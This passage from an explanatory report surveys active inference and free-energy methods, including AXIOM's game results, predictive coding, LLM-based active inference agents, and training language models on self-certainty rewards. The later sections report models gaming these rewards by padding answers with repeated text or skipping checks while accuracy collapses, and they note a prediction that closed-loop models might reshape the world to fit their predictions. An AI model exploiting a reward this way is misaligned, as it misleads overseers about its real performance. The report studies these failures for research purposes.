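| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

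AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its average was lower than both baselines' in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text says that AXIOM matched or beat them in every game. Its large leads in Fruits, Gold and Hunt are impressive for an agent that learns one frame at a time. With longer training, the baselines improved in games where they had seemed no better than random.

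Removing information gain raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that seeking information leads the agent into states that are informative but lose points. Nuijten and de Vries found that information gain helped in problems where the agent receives no useful reward until it finds the goal. Gameworld gives frequent feedback, so the agent can learn what to do from its rewards.

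### The company's claims and what the games can show

VERSES AI promoted the results heavily. Its *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google’s Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* (2025) announced that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3, 97% more efficient and 39 times faster at learning. Ten days later, its *VERSES® “Digital Brain” Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025) raised the efficiency figure to "99% less compute".

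VERSES AI's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* gives the underlying numbers on a scale where 0 is random play, 0.5 is competent play and 1 is optimal play.

| Measure | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Steps to reach competence | 3,175 | 24,207 | 16,638 |
| GPU hours to reach competence | 0.16 | 6.23 | 0.58 |
| Parameters | 0.95 million | 420 million | 6.5 million |

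The 60% comes from dividing 0.77 by 0.48, and the 39 times is the ratio of GPU hours, which corresponds to 97% less compute. In the company's own table, 99% is the reduction in model size, so the later release appears to have confused model size with compute. The reduction in compute was smaller relative to BBF, with AXIOM reaching competence in 3.6 times less GPU time, or about 72% less.

AXIOM needed 7.6 times fewer steps than DreamerV3, so the 39-fold figure implies that each step was also about five times faster. The timings in *AXIOM* suggest a smaller difference, with model updates and planning taking 0.27 to 0.55 seconds per step, compared with 1.04 seconds for DreamerV3. BBF took 0.135 seconds per step because it does no planning, so AXIOM's advantage over BBF comes from needing fewer steps.

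The data consultancy Soothsayer Analytics checked the mathematics, code and results for VERSES. This makes the measurements more credible but does not address whether the games were a fair test. AXIOM is built to assume that the world consists of objects that have consistent colours and shapes, move continuously, and affect one another only when close. The games satisfy these assumptions, whereas DreamerV3 and BBF have to learn such regularities from pixels.

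The Gameworld results therefore show how much less data an agent needs when its designers give it the right assumptions. AXIOM's average score also rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers tuned the distance at which objects interact for each game, instead of letting the agent learn it. The results do not show that AXIOM could cope with a world its designers had not described.

Harder benchmarks such as Atari and Minecraft would have been a better test, but the AXIOM paper leaves them to future work because the system would first need a way to discover its basic assumptions from data. VERSES AI had said in early 2024 that it aimed to match the best methods on Atari games with a tenth of the usual 100,000 training steps. Text has no objects with positions and colours, so designers would need to find something to use in their place, and nobody knows what that should be.

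### The end of AI research at VERSES

By late 2025, VERSES AI had cut staff and narrowed its focus to financial services, smart cities and robotics. It had also arranged financing with a nominal value of 14 million Canadian dollars, with a first instalment of 700,000.

On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced it would end its AI research and development. It cited its limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. David Scott, who had become interim chief executive in February, said four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. The company's president and its chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, including about unpaid wages. Friston also resigned, but the statement gives no reason.

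The closure is weak evidence about active inference, because a company with a good method can still run out of money, and VERSES reported no experiment in which the approach failed to scale. However, the company's product, Genius, was supposed to show that these methods were useful to businesses, and a year after AXIOM the company could not find a buyer or enough investment to continue. The closure also ended the field's most visible effort to build larger systems, although AXIOM's code remains available for academic research.

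Some investors still backed the idea in February 2026, when Stanhope AI raised $8 million to build active inference systems for machines that move through the physical world. The neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran founded Stanhope with Friston in 2023, according to UCLB (2026), the commercialisation company of University College London. *Stanhope AI raises $8M for a new approach to AI* (Lunden, 2026) reports that the company is testing its technology on drones and robots. Academic work has also continued, with Nuijten and de Vries, who work at Eindhoven University of Technology and the company Lazy Dynamics, publishing their control experiments in November 2026.

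### Predictive coding networks

A separate line of research uses free energy to replace backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a neural network. Backpropagation computes the error at the output and passes it back through each layer in turn. A predictive coding network first adjusts the activity of its hidden units to make the mismatch between neighbouring layers as small as possible, then changes the weights.

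Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, write the quantity that such a network minimises as

F = loss + (β/2) × Σ (activity − predicted activity)²

where the sum runs over the units and β sets how strongly the network penalises disagreement between layers. This is a variational free energy, up to a constant, if each belief is a single value and the noise follows a bell curve.

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and both weights are 1. The input is 1 and the target is 2, so an ordinary forward pass gives an output of 1 and an error of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the methods change the weights in these proportions:

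| Method | Hidden activity | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive coding, β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Predictive coding, β = 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Predictive coding updates each weight using only the activity and error next to it. The brain may learn in a similar way, and the method could suit chips that store and process information in the same place. With a large β, predictive coding gives almost the same updates as backpropagation.

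Depth is the main difficulty. If each round of adjustment moves a unit by a tenth of the neighbouring error, the first correction to reach a unit ten layers from the output is a ten-billionth of the original error. More rounds strengthen the signal but take more time. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) addressed this by connecting selected hidden layers directly to the output error. They trained networks of up to 128 layers on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and depth had little effect on accuracy.

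*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) adds variables called multipliers to each layer and adjusts them along with the activities. This brings the updates closer to those of backpropagation, while each layer still exchanges information only with its neighbours. Prada and colleagues credit the method with training 1,000-layer residual networks, in which each layer makes a small change to the previous layer's output.

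Prada and colleagues instead changed the network's layout. In a chain of N units, an error signal needs about N rounds to reach the far end. They proved that when units are spread across a flat surface, the number of rounds any local learning rule needs grows at least as fast as √N, and they found layouts that come close to this limit. In a layout of 65,536 units, the farthest unit was 258 steps from the output, although the longest computation still passed through every unit. But they trained only much smaller networks. With 256 units, accuracy was 97.6% on MNIST and 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation.

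*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a much shallower network, with 10 layers, trained on the hardest of these tasks. ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Equilibrium propagation nudges the network's output towards the right answer and measures how the rest of the network responds. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% for a network trained by backpropagation. The researchers believe this is the first predictive coding network trained at that scale.

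Language models are a much larger step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, reports training networks of more than 100 layers on simple tasks. It describes scaling local learning to large datasets as the main challenge, and language models trained on trillions of tokens as an even harder case. Even if predictive coding became an alternative to backpropagation at that scale, it would not by itself supply a new primary objective. The network in the ImageNet experiment still learned to match human-supplied labels, and a language model trained with predictive coding could still use next-token prediction as its loss.

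## Designs that combine active inference with language models

Pretrained language models already contain a broad model of how the world produces observations, which designers of active inference agents struggle to build by hand. Several researchers have therefore combined language models with active inference. Most of their designs leave the language model unchanged and use free energy to choose its next prompt, question or line of reasoning.

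### The loop between action and perception

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already act on the world. Their text appears on web pages, people carry out the plans they write, other software uses their output, and readers pick up ideas from them. Some of these effects reach the text that later models train on. In 2023 this loop was slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and mostly did not feed the effects of deployment back into training.

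The argument is partly a reply to Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, who hold that living things, unlike generative AI systems, ground their understanding in acting and seeing what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think that tighter feedback could remove most of this difference. They also trace some hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, to the way models learn. They compare pretraining to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, setting and group of speakers. A listener with no other contact with the world could not easily tell current events from a fantasy story.

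Kulveit and colleagues define a loop as tighter when the results of a model's actions return sooner, make up more of the training data, and are used to train a successor that keeps more of the old weights. Today's agents have closed the loop within a task but only partly in training. An agent that runs a command reads the output before choosing its next command, but its weights do not change. K2-Horizon's search expert learned from practice on the live web, but it was rewarded for completing tasks, not for predicting what a website would return. Pretraining on records of agents at work can teach a model the consequences of actions, although another model may have taken those actions. The tightest loop that Kulveit and colleagues foresaw was continuous learning from users' responses, but K2-Horizon's weights stay fixed after training.

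They also predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. Next-token training alone gives little reason to expect this, because each training step fits the model's probabilities to fixed text and does not reward an earlier output for making later text more predictable. An objective that scores actions by their expected results could reward this.

### A language model as the world model

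Wen proposes adding such an objective. In his design, a language model suggests possible states of the world and possible plans, with brief reasoning for each, and the agent takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. The language model replaces the hand-built tables that link states to observations. The agent also refines the language model as it gains experience. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) likewise proposes using language models to represent an agent's beliefs and goals, mainly for safety.

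Wen illustrates the design with a hypothetical laboratory assistant that is preparing an enzyme test when an indicator turns yellow. The assistant's variational free energy rises from 0.5 to 3.2, and it becomes 94% confident that the mixture is acidic. It then compares three plans. The last column applies the usual e^(−G) rule for choosing among them.

| Plan | G in Wen's example | Probability of choosing it |
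|---|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then add base carefully | 0.2 | 40% |
| Ask a person | 0.4 | 33% |
| Add base immediately | 0.6 | 27% |

Wen's assistant always takes the plan with the lowest score, so it measures first. An assistant that sampled its plans would add base immediately 27% of the time, the hazard its preferences are meant to prevent. Multiplying every score by ten would reduce this to under 2%. The design's safety therefore depends on how strongly someone sets the preferences, as it would with a reward.

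The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It does not specify how to calculate G with a language model, which is the hardest part. A model can write "0.2" next to a plan, but calculating G requires averaging over the observations the plan might produce and working out how each would change the agent's beliefs. Wen expects the design to become more feasible as models reason better. Models now score well above the 60–80% accuracy he cites on hard reasoning benchmarks, but better reasoning does not determine how the agent should represent and update its beliefs.

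### Choosing prompts and questions

*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping the beliefs in small tables outside the language model. Its active inference agent manages a research assistant built from several language models. At each step, the agent can select one of 33 prompt combinations, run one of 11 searches, or do nothing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the results on an 11-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. The agent learns which scores tend to follow each choice and uses G to plan two steps ahead.

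The agent mostly searched during roughly the first 40 steps and mostly tested prompts after that, which Prakki interprets as a shift from exploration to exploitation. But he did not compare the agent with another way of choosing prompts or check the assistant's answers against known answers.

The agent's settings also made it overconfident. Its tables began with a count of 1 for each of the 11 possible scores, and every observation added 50 to the count for the observed score. After a single score of 7, an agent that knew which prompt it had used would expect another 7 with probability 51/61, or 84%. Adding 1 instead of 50 would give 17%. Because so little uncertainty remains after one score, information gain can do little to correct a lucky or unlucky first score.

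Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, studied when an assistant should ask a question before acting. If the agent has no preference among the possible answers, and the answers are reliable, minimising G reduces to a simple rule. The agent should ask when

information gain > λ × cost

where λ sets how much information a unit of cost is worth. Suppose eight items are equally likely. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gains 0.693 nats, while one that separates a single item from the other seven gains 0.377. If asking costs the equivalent of 0.5 nats, only the first question is worthwhile.

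In one study, seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played a version of Twenty Questions with 25 to 300 items. The models narrowed down the possibilities but used more questions than the best possible strategy would. This gives some support for calculating information gain explicitly instead of relying on a language model to choose its own questions.

In another experiment, a model wrote product descriptions for a user who had not specified a style. The system could first ask about tone, length and format. When it chose questions using a rule that weighed uncertainty against the number of tokens used, it produced acceptable descriptions for 37.5% of 24 held-out tasks, compared with 4.2% when it asked nothing, and used about twice as many tokens. However, the researchers set how much each attribute counted in the rule. They gave tone the lowest weight, and the automatic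 checker did not assess tone. The experiment shows that well-chosen questions help, but the researchers supplied much of the knowledge needed to choose them. Dutta and colleagues do not present active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning.

### Steering the model's reasoning

*Active Inference Control*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, describes a controller for s1, a language model whose developers improved its answers by letting it reason for longer. At each step, the controller lets s1 continue, stops it when it has a confident solution, or intervenes to correct a failing line of thought. The controller is an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, and it takes s1's internal embeddings as input. The paper reports that s1 was more accurate with the controller than with a fixed token budget on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K and OpenBookQA.

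Such a controller needs feedback about the reasoning but not free energy. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a similar controller in terms of metacognition, or thinking about thinking. This controller lets a model continue reasoning, compresses the reasoning or stops it. It intervened more often on GPQA than on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where long reasoning remained useful.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ODAR*, use free energy more explicitly to decide how much computation a question deserves. Their system first estimates the question's difficulty from 24 features. Easy questions go to GPT-5.1 alone, medium ones also go to Claude 4.5 Sonnet for checking, and hard ones get one answer from GPT-5.1 and five from Claude. The system then selects the answer with the lowest score on

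F ≈ average surprise per character + 0.1 × variance of the token surprises

after adjusting for differences between the two models. This formula no longer contains a belief about hidden causes. It favours answers that the model finds consistently predictable, and such answers can still be wrong.

The difficulty estimate is also a loose substitute for G. The estimator that Ma and colleagues trained predicts the average of the fast model's failure rate and the time people need for a problem, as a fraction of the longest time in the data. A problem that takes half the longest time and that GPT-5.1 gets wrong 40% of the time has a difficulty of 0.45, which counts as medium. Solving time is supposed to represent the value of information, but more attempts at a slow problem would not necessarily be informative.

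ODAR still performed well, averaging 89.6% across 23 benchmarks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.1 alone and 83.6% for self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. It made an average of 2.55 model calls per question, about half as many as self-consistency with five answers. A version with open models averaged 84.4% on eight benchmarks, against 82.0% for self-consistency, at 82% lower cost. ODAR also beat random allocation of the same amount of computation by 8.3%, so directing effort to harder questions helps, though an ordinary difficulty predictor could serve the same purpose.

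### Choosing conversational moves

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most complete use of G with a language model. Its system, PUMA, conducts motivational interviews, a form of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. PUMA maintains a belief about whether the client is not yet considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. It predicts how possible moves would affect the client, uses G to choose one, and then writes a reply.

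The researchers compared PUMA with other automated counsellors that used the same language models and spoke to the same simulated clients. The table gives the share of clients who reached the preparation stage and the average number of turns.

| Counsellor | Prepared, Qwen3-8B | Turns | Prepared, Llama-3.1-8B | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS | 7% | 19.8 | 3% | 19.7 |
| CAMI-text | 31% | 16.8 | 52% | 13.9 |
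| DIIR | 52% | 13.1 | 59% | 11.9 |
| PUMA | 75.9% | 12.2 | 83% | 10.7 |

These percentages are based on 29 clients. With Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 22 of them to the preparation stage and DIIR brought 15. PUMA's total fell to 18 without action selection by G, and to 16 without both the world model and the planning. Selecting actions by G may therefore account for about four of PUMA's 22 successes, which is encouraging but too few to be conclusive.

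A counsellor that probes for information also has an advantage in the simulator. Each client has a profile with sentences about beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans, and the client becomes more ready to change when the counsellor's words match one of them. PUMA touched on 62% of these sentences with Qwen3-8B, compared with 34% for DIIR. A real person might not respond so reliably. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated PUMA's counselling 4.37 out of 5 and that of the human counsellors in the dataset 3.85, but the difference may reflect a bias in the rating model.

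PUMA's version of G also differs from the standard one. Information gain is the uncertainty before the client's reply minus the uncertainty after it, but Luo and colleagues drop the first term because they assume it barely varies between moves. If it does vary, a move that makes the client's next state certain, and so gives PUMA no information, can score as well as a question that reveals which of two states the client is in.

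The explicit belief only slightly improved PUMA's estimates of the client's current stage. PUMA identified the stage correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a language model given a long prompt.

### Whether free energy trains the language model

None of the tested systems trains a large language model on free energy.

| Design | What learns | What it learns from | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
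| Wen (untested) | The language model, by an unspecified method | The agent's own experience | Pretrained, then updated |
| Prakki | Tables for prompts and searches | Scores from GPT-4o-mini | Frozen |
| Dutta and colleagues | Beliefs about the hidden item, style or best prompt | Answers and test results | Frozen |
| *Active Inference Control* | A small classifier | s1's internal embeddings | Frozen |
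| Ma and colleagues | A difficulty estimator | Solving times and failure rates | Frozen |
| Luo and colleagues | Beliefs about the client, within a conversation | The client's replies | Frozen |

The tested designs apply free energy on top of a language model that next-token prediction and later training have already made useful. They do not use it as the model's pretraining loss or as a later reward, or to choose its training data. Even in this limited role, its contribution can be hard to isolate. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement by having a language model explain a small active inference agent that tracks German electricity demand. The paper states that active inference is "not load-bearing for the results", because any system with an explicit, regularly updated belief would have worked.

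Some 2026 papers connect free energy to training a model's weights, but not to pretraining a language model that acts. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) uses free energy as a reward after pretraining. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, which are world models that predict learned features of their input instead of raw pixels. It derives a condition under which their existing training loss counts as a variational free energy, and adds a way to choose actions by expected free energy (G). *VJEPA* (2026) gives such models explicit probability distributions, but describes the result as a model of how beliefs change, not a full active inference agent.

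No published language model appears to have been trained from scratch by minimising variational free energy and choosing its actions by expected free energy, G. The closest are language models with hidden variables, such as those of Kong and colleagues and Fleuret's Free Transformer, but these have no preferences and do not choose actions to gain information.

Wen replies that an agent need not start from random parameters. Training on text gives a language model broad knowledge of objects, people and how events usually unfold, which no designer could write into tables. He also cites evidence that transformers approximate Bayesian inference, for example by inferring a hidden concept from the examples in a prompt. The reply is reasonable because next-token loss is already the free energy of a model without hidden variables, and reinforcement learning on language models also needs a pretrained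 model.

A good predictor of text can be a poor predictor of its own actions' effects. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. The drug will often precede death in hospital records, so a model trained on them may expect the drug to kill a mildly ill patient. Such a model treats the choice of drug as evidence of how sick the patient is, which is valid when a doctor made the choice but not when the model did. Kulveit and colleagues make the related suggestion that models should distinguish their own output from their input. Wen's agent could correct such mistakes by learning from the results of its own actions, but Wen leaves the method to future research.

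## Training language models on their own certainty

In 2025, several research groups began training language models with rewards that are high when a model writes text to which it assigns high probability, or when it keeps giving the same answer. This is the opposite of curiosity training that rewards a model for prediction errors.

Neither curiosity rewards nor certainty rewards require anyone to know the right answer, so developers could in principle use both on questions that no person can solve. But a curious agent becomes more certain by seeking out what it is uncertain about and observing the result, while a model rewarded for its own certainty observes nothing new. It can increase its reward only by changing its probabilities or by writing text that is easier to predict, much as an agent can avoid surprise by staying in a dark room where nothing happens.

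### Certainty and agreement as rewards

Developers can measure certainty from the probabilities behind a single answer or from the agreement among several answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of these two kinds. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies the answers.)

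Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards an answer of T tokens for its self-certainty:

r = (1/T) × Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Other methods use negative entropy,

r = −(1/T) × Σ H(pₜ)

or the average log probability of the tokens that the model wrote,

r = (1/T) × Σ ln pₜ(yₜ)

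where yₜ is the token at position t. This last reward is the next-token loss on the model's own output with the sign reversed.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens. The table compares self-certainty and negative entropy at a single position.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.386 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.430 | −0.940 |
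| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.075 | −0.168 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.415 | −0.708 |

In the last row, the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is the highest in the table. Self-certainty depends more on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens than on whether it strongly favors one of the likely ones.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a majority vote instead. The model answers a question N times, and each answer earns

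r = 1 if it matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

If five of eight answers are "4" and three are "13", GRPO gives each "4" an advantage of 0.77 and each "13" an advantage of −1.29. Training then makes "4" more likely, even if the right answer is "13".

The idea of training a model on its own certainty is older than language models, and He and colleagues trace it to work from 2004 that trained classifiers on unlabelled examples by minimising the entropy of their predictions. Such training works if the model's confident or common answers tend to be right. Yang and colleagues caution that low surprise shows only that a text is probable under the model, and that neither surprise nor entropy gives the probability that an answer is correct.

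### Early gains

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open Qwen models on three certainty rewards. The table shows their results with the self-certainty reward on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder math problems.

| Model | Training steps | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base model) | 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% |
| | 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| | 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% |
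| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base model with extra mathematical training) | 0 | 53.2% | 26.5% |
| | 20 | 63.0% | 74.2% |
| | 80 | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (fine-tuned to follow instructions) | 0 | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| | 20 | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| | 80 | 49.6% | 74.5% |

The ordinary base model improved quickly and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. Only the mathematical model was still improving after 80 steps.

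Much of the early gain came from formatting. The test counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Of 496 answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave on MATH500 before training, 291 were correct, but 31 of those were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, 289 were correct and only one of them was in the wrong format. The number that counted therefore rose by 28, although the number of correct answers fell by two. After 40 steps, only 261 were correct. (The paper's text gives 235, because its table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers in that row.)

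Zhang and colleagues explain the change in format by showing how the models reason. A model that is more certain stops sooner. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer after about 2,900 tokens, but kept looking for other ways to check it until it hit the length limit without boxing anything.

TTRL produced larger gains. He et al. report results for two Qwen math models that trained for 100 passes on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, without seeing the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 68.1% of the problems on a single attempt. Before training, even the most common of its 1,024 answers to each problem was right only 50.8% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

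### How a majority vote sharpens a model

He and colleagues argue that these rewards improve a model by sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers it already favoured. With majority voting, this follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full optimisation step changes it to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

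With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. Suppose the majority answer starts with probability 0.40 and the next most common answer with 0.35.

| Full steps | Majority answer | Next most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. If it is, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%. If the other answer is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%.

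In practice, each training update covers only part of a full step. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer, meaning the most common one, still approaches 1 if that answer stays the same throughout training and each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the full step. They checked this on four problems, using 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

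In the proof, each step's KL penalty is relative to the model just before that step. A penalty relative to the original model would stop the majority answer's probability from rising above 0.64 when β = 1, but developers who use such a penalty usually make it much weaker. At β = 0.005, the optimal policy still puts almost all its probability on the majority answer. He et al. tried this value and found that it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

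The theorem covers only majority voting. For most certainty rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument that more probable answers earn higher rewards and so become more probable still. The argument does not apply to self-certainty, because a less probable answer can have higher self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues partly address this case by showing that rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy in a simplified model, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

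Sharpening cannot be the only effect of training a real network. If every question kept its original majority answer, a model's final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which that answer was right. TTRL beat this limit by 17 percentage points with the larger model, or about five of the 30 problems. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, probably because learning on one problem affected the answers to others. He and colleagues see this as evidence that TTRL truly improves a model's ability. But the evidence comes from two models of one family on 30 problems, and the researchers acknowledge concerns that Qwen models may have seen benchmark problems in pretraining.

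### From improvement to collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, one with rewards based on majority voting and the other with rewards based on the correct answers. They tested both on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model trained by majority vote matched or beat the one trained on correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

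For all five rewards, the researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per question. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. More attempts per question hastened the collapse, even though they should make a vote more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for one pass through the data with eight or fewer. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

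He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of these rewards and that engineering can only postpone it. Yuxin Zuo and other creators of TTRL co-wrote the paper, which makes its negative conclusion more credible.

However, the theorem does not fully explain the collapse. If the models had only sharpened their original answers, they would have kept the correct ones, but some ended up wrong on almost every question. So their majority answers must have changed for the worse. One possible reason is that a network uses the same parameters for all questions, so it can increase agreement by learning to give the same easily repeated answer to every question.

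The same researchers looked for sharpening within single problems. They took 25 problems from MATH500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each one for 100 passes, using the average log probability as the reward. For 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right for two problems and from right to wrong for one. Confidence increased in those three cases as well.

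Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. Even so, the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them, and the result may not hold for problems in general.

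### Short answers and repetition

How a model collapses depends on the reward. He and colleagues tested five rewards, one of which is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.00003. The model therefore learned to give answers that were too short.

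Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but rewards repetition. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average log probability of −0.5 per token. If the model then repeats a sentence for another 900 tokens, with an average of −0.01, its reward rises to −0.059. Models trained on negative entropy or average log probability learned to pad their answers with repeated text. Models trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly.

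He and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens would reduce the tendency to give short answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues found that it did not in programming, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems with four certainty rewards, all averaged over tokens. Between steps 10 and 100, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition increased. With GRPO and rewards from test cases, responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens.

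Zhang and colleagues suggest why even an averaged reward can shorten reasoning. They tracked 14 words, such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", that tend to appear where the next step is uncertain. A model can raise its average certainty by leaving out these words and the checks that follow them. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of the 14 words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps of training on self-certainty. After 80 steps of training on negative entropy, the same model added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 in one problem, got −5 instead of −13, and gave its answer without checking.

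On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, certainty rewards at first worked about as well as rewards based on test cases. The model trained on negative entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for the one trained with test cases. But all four certainty-trained models then levelled off or declined, and the one trained on self-certainty had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. The range of problems the models could solve also narrowed. Given 32 attempts per problem, a model trained on the gap between its two most probable tokens solved 76.7% of the 2024 AIME problems at step 80 but 60% at step 105. Two of Jin's co-authors, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had helped create Intuitor.

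The study also tested whether training on self-certainty could prepare a model for training with test cases. After 50 steps on self-certainty and 40 more with test cases, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with test cases alone. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it only to 12.0%. A short warm-up might save some test runs, but it did not improve the final result, and a long one left the model worse off even after the 40 steps with test cases.

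Jin and colleagues did not test majority voting, because two programs can do the same thing with different code. Developers can group programs by their output, but they need a safe environment to run them in and suitable inputs. Providing these is part of the work that intrinsic rewards are supposed to avoid.

### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 problems, using three random seeds, and found the same threshold.

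The researchers suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as large with 512. GRPO may be another reason, because a problem stops affecting training once all attempts at it give the same answer. With 32 problems, this soon happens with all of them and training largely stops, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the answers differ.

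Training on small datasets was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. The model trained on 32 problems selected because the majority answer was almost always incorrect, and it still improved on separate competition problems. It could not have learned to solve those from the answers it was rewarded for, so the gain probably came from more general habits, such as finishing a solution in the right format.

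These results favour test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the questions it has to answer. TTRL's gains on the AIME problems came from training this way. But when Jin and colleagues tried it with certainty rewards on 279 programming problems, training still collapsed, though later. Responses became much shorter at around step 70, and accuracy with the self-certainty reward fell from 16% to 10%. The two studies do not conflict, because the threshold found by He and colleagues lies between 128 and 512 problems, and 279 could be on either side of it.

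A method that stays safe by using little data is hard to scale. Certainty counts as a primary objective when it is the only reward in a training stage, but performance does not keep improving with more compute. The method also depends on earlier training, because an untrained network could get a high certainty reward by becoming confident in meaningless text.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

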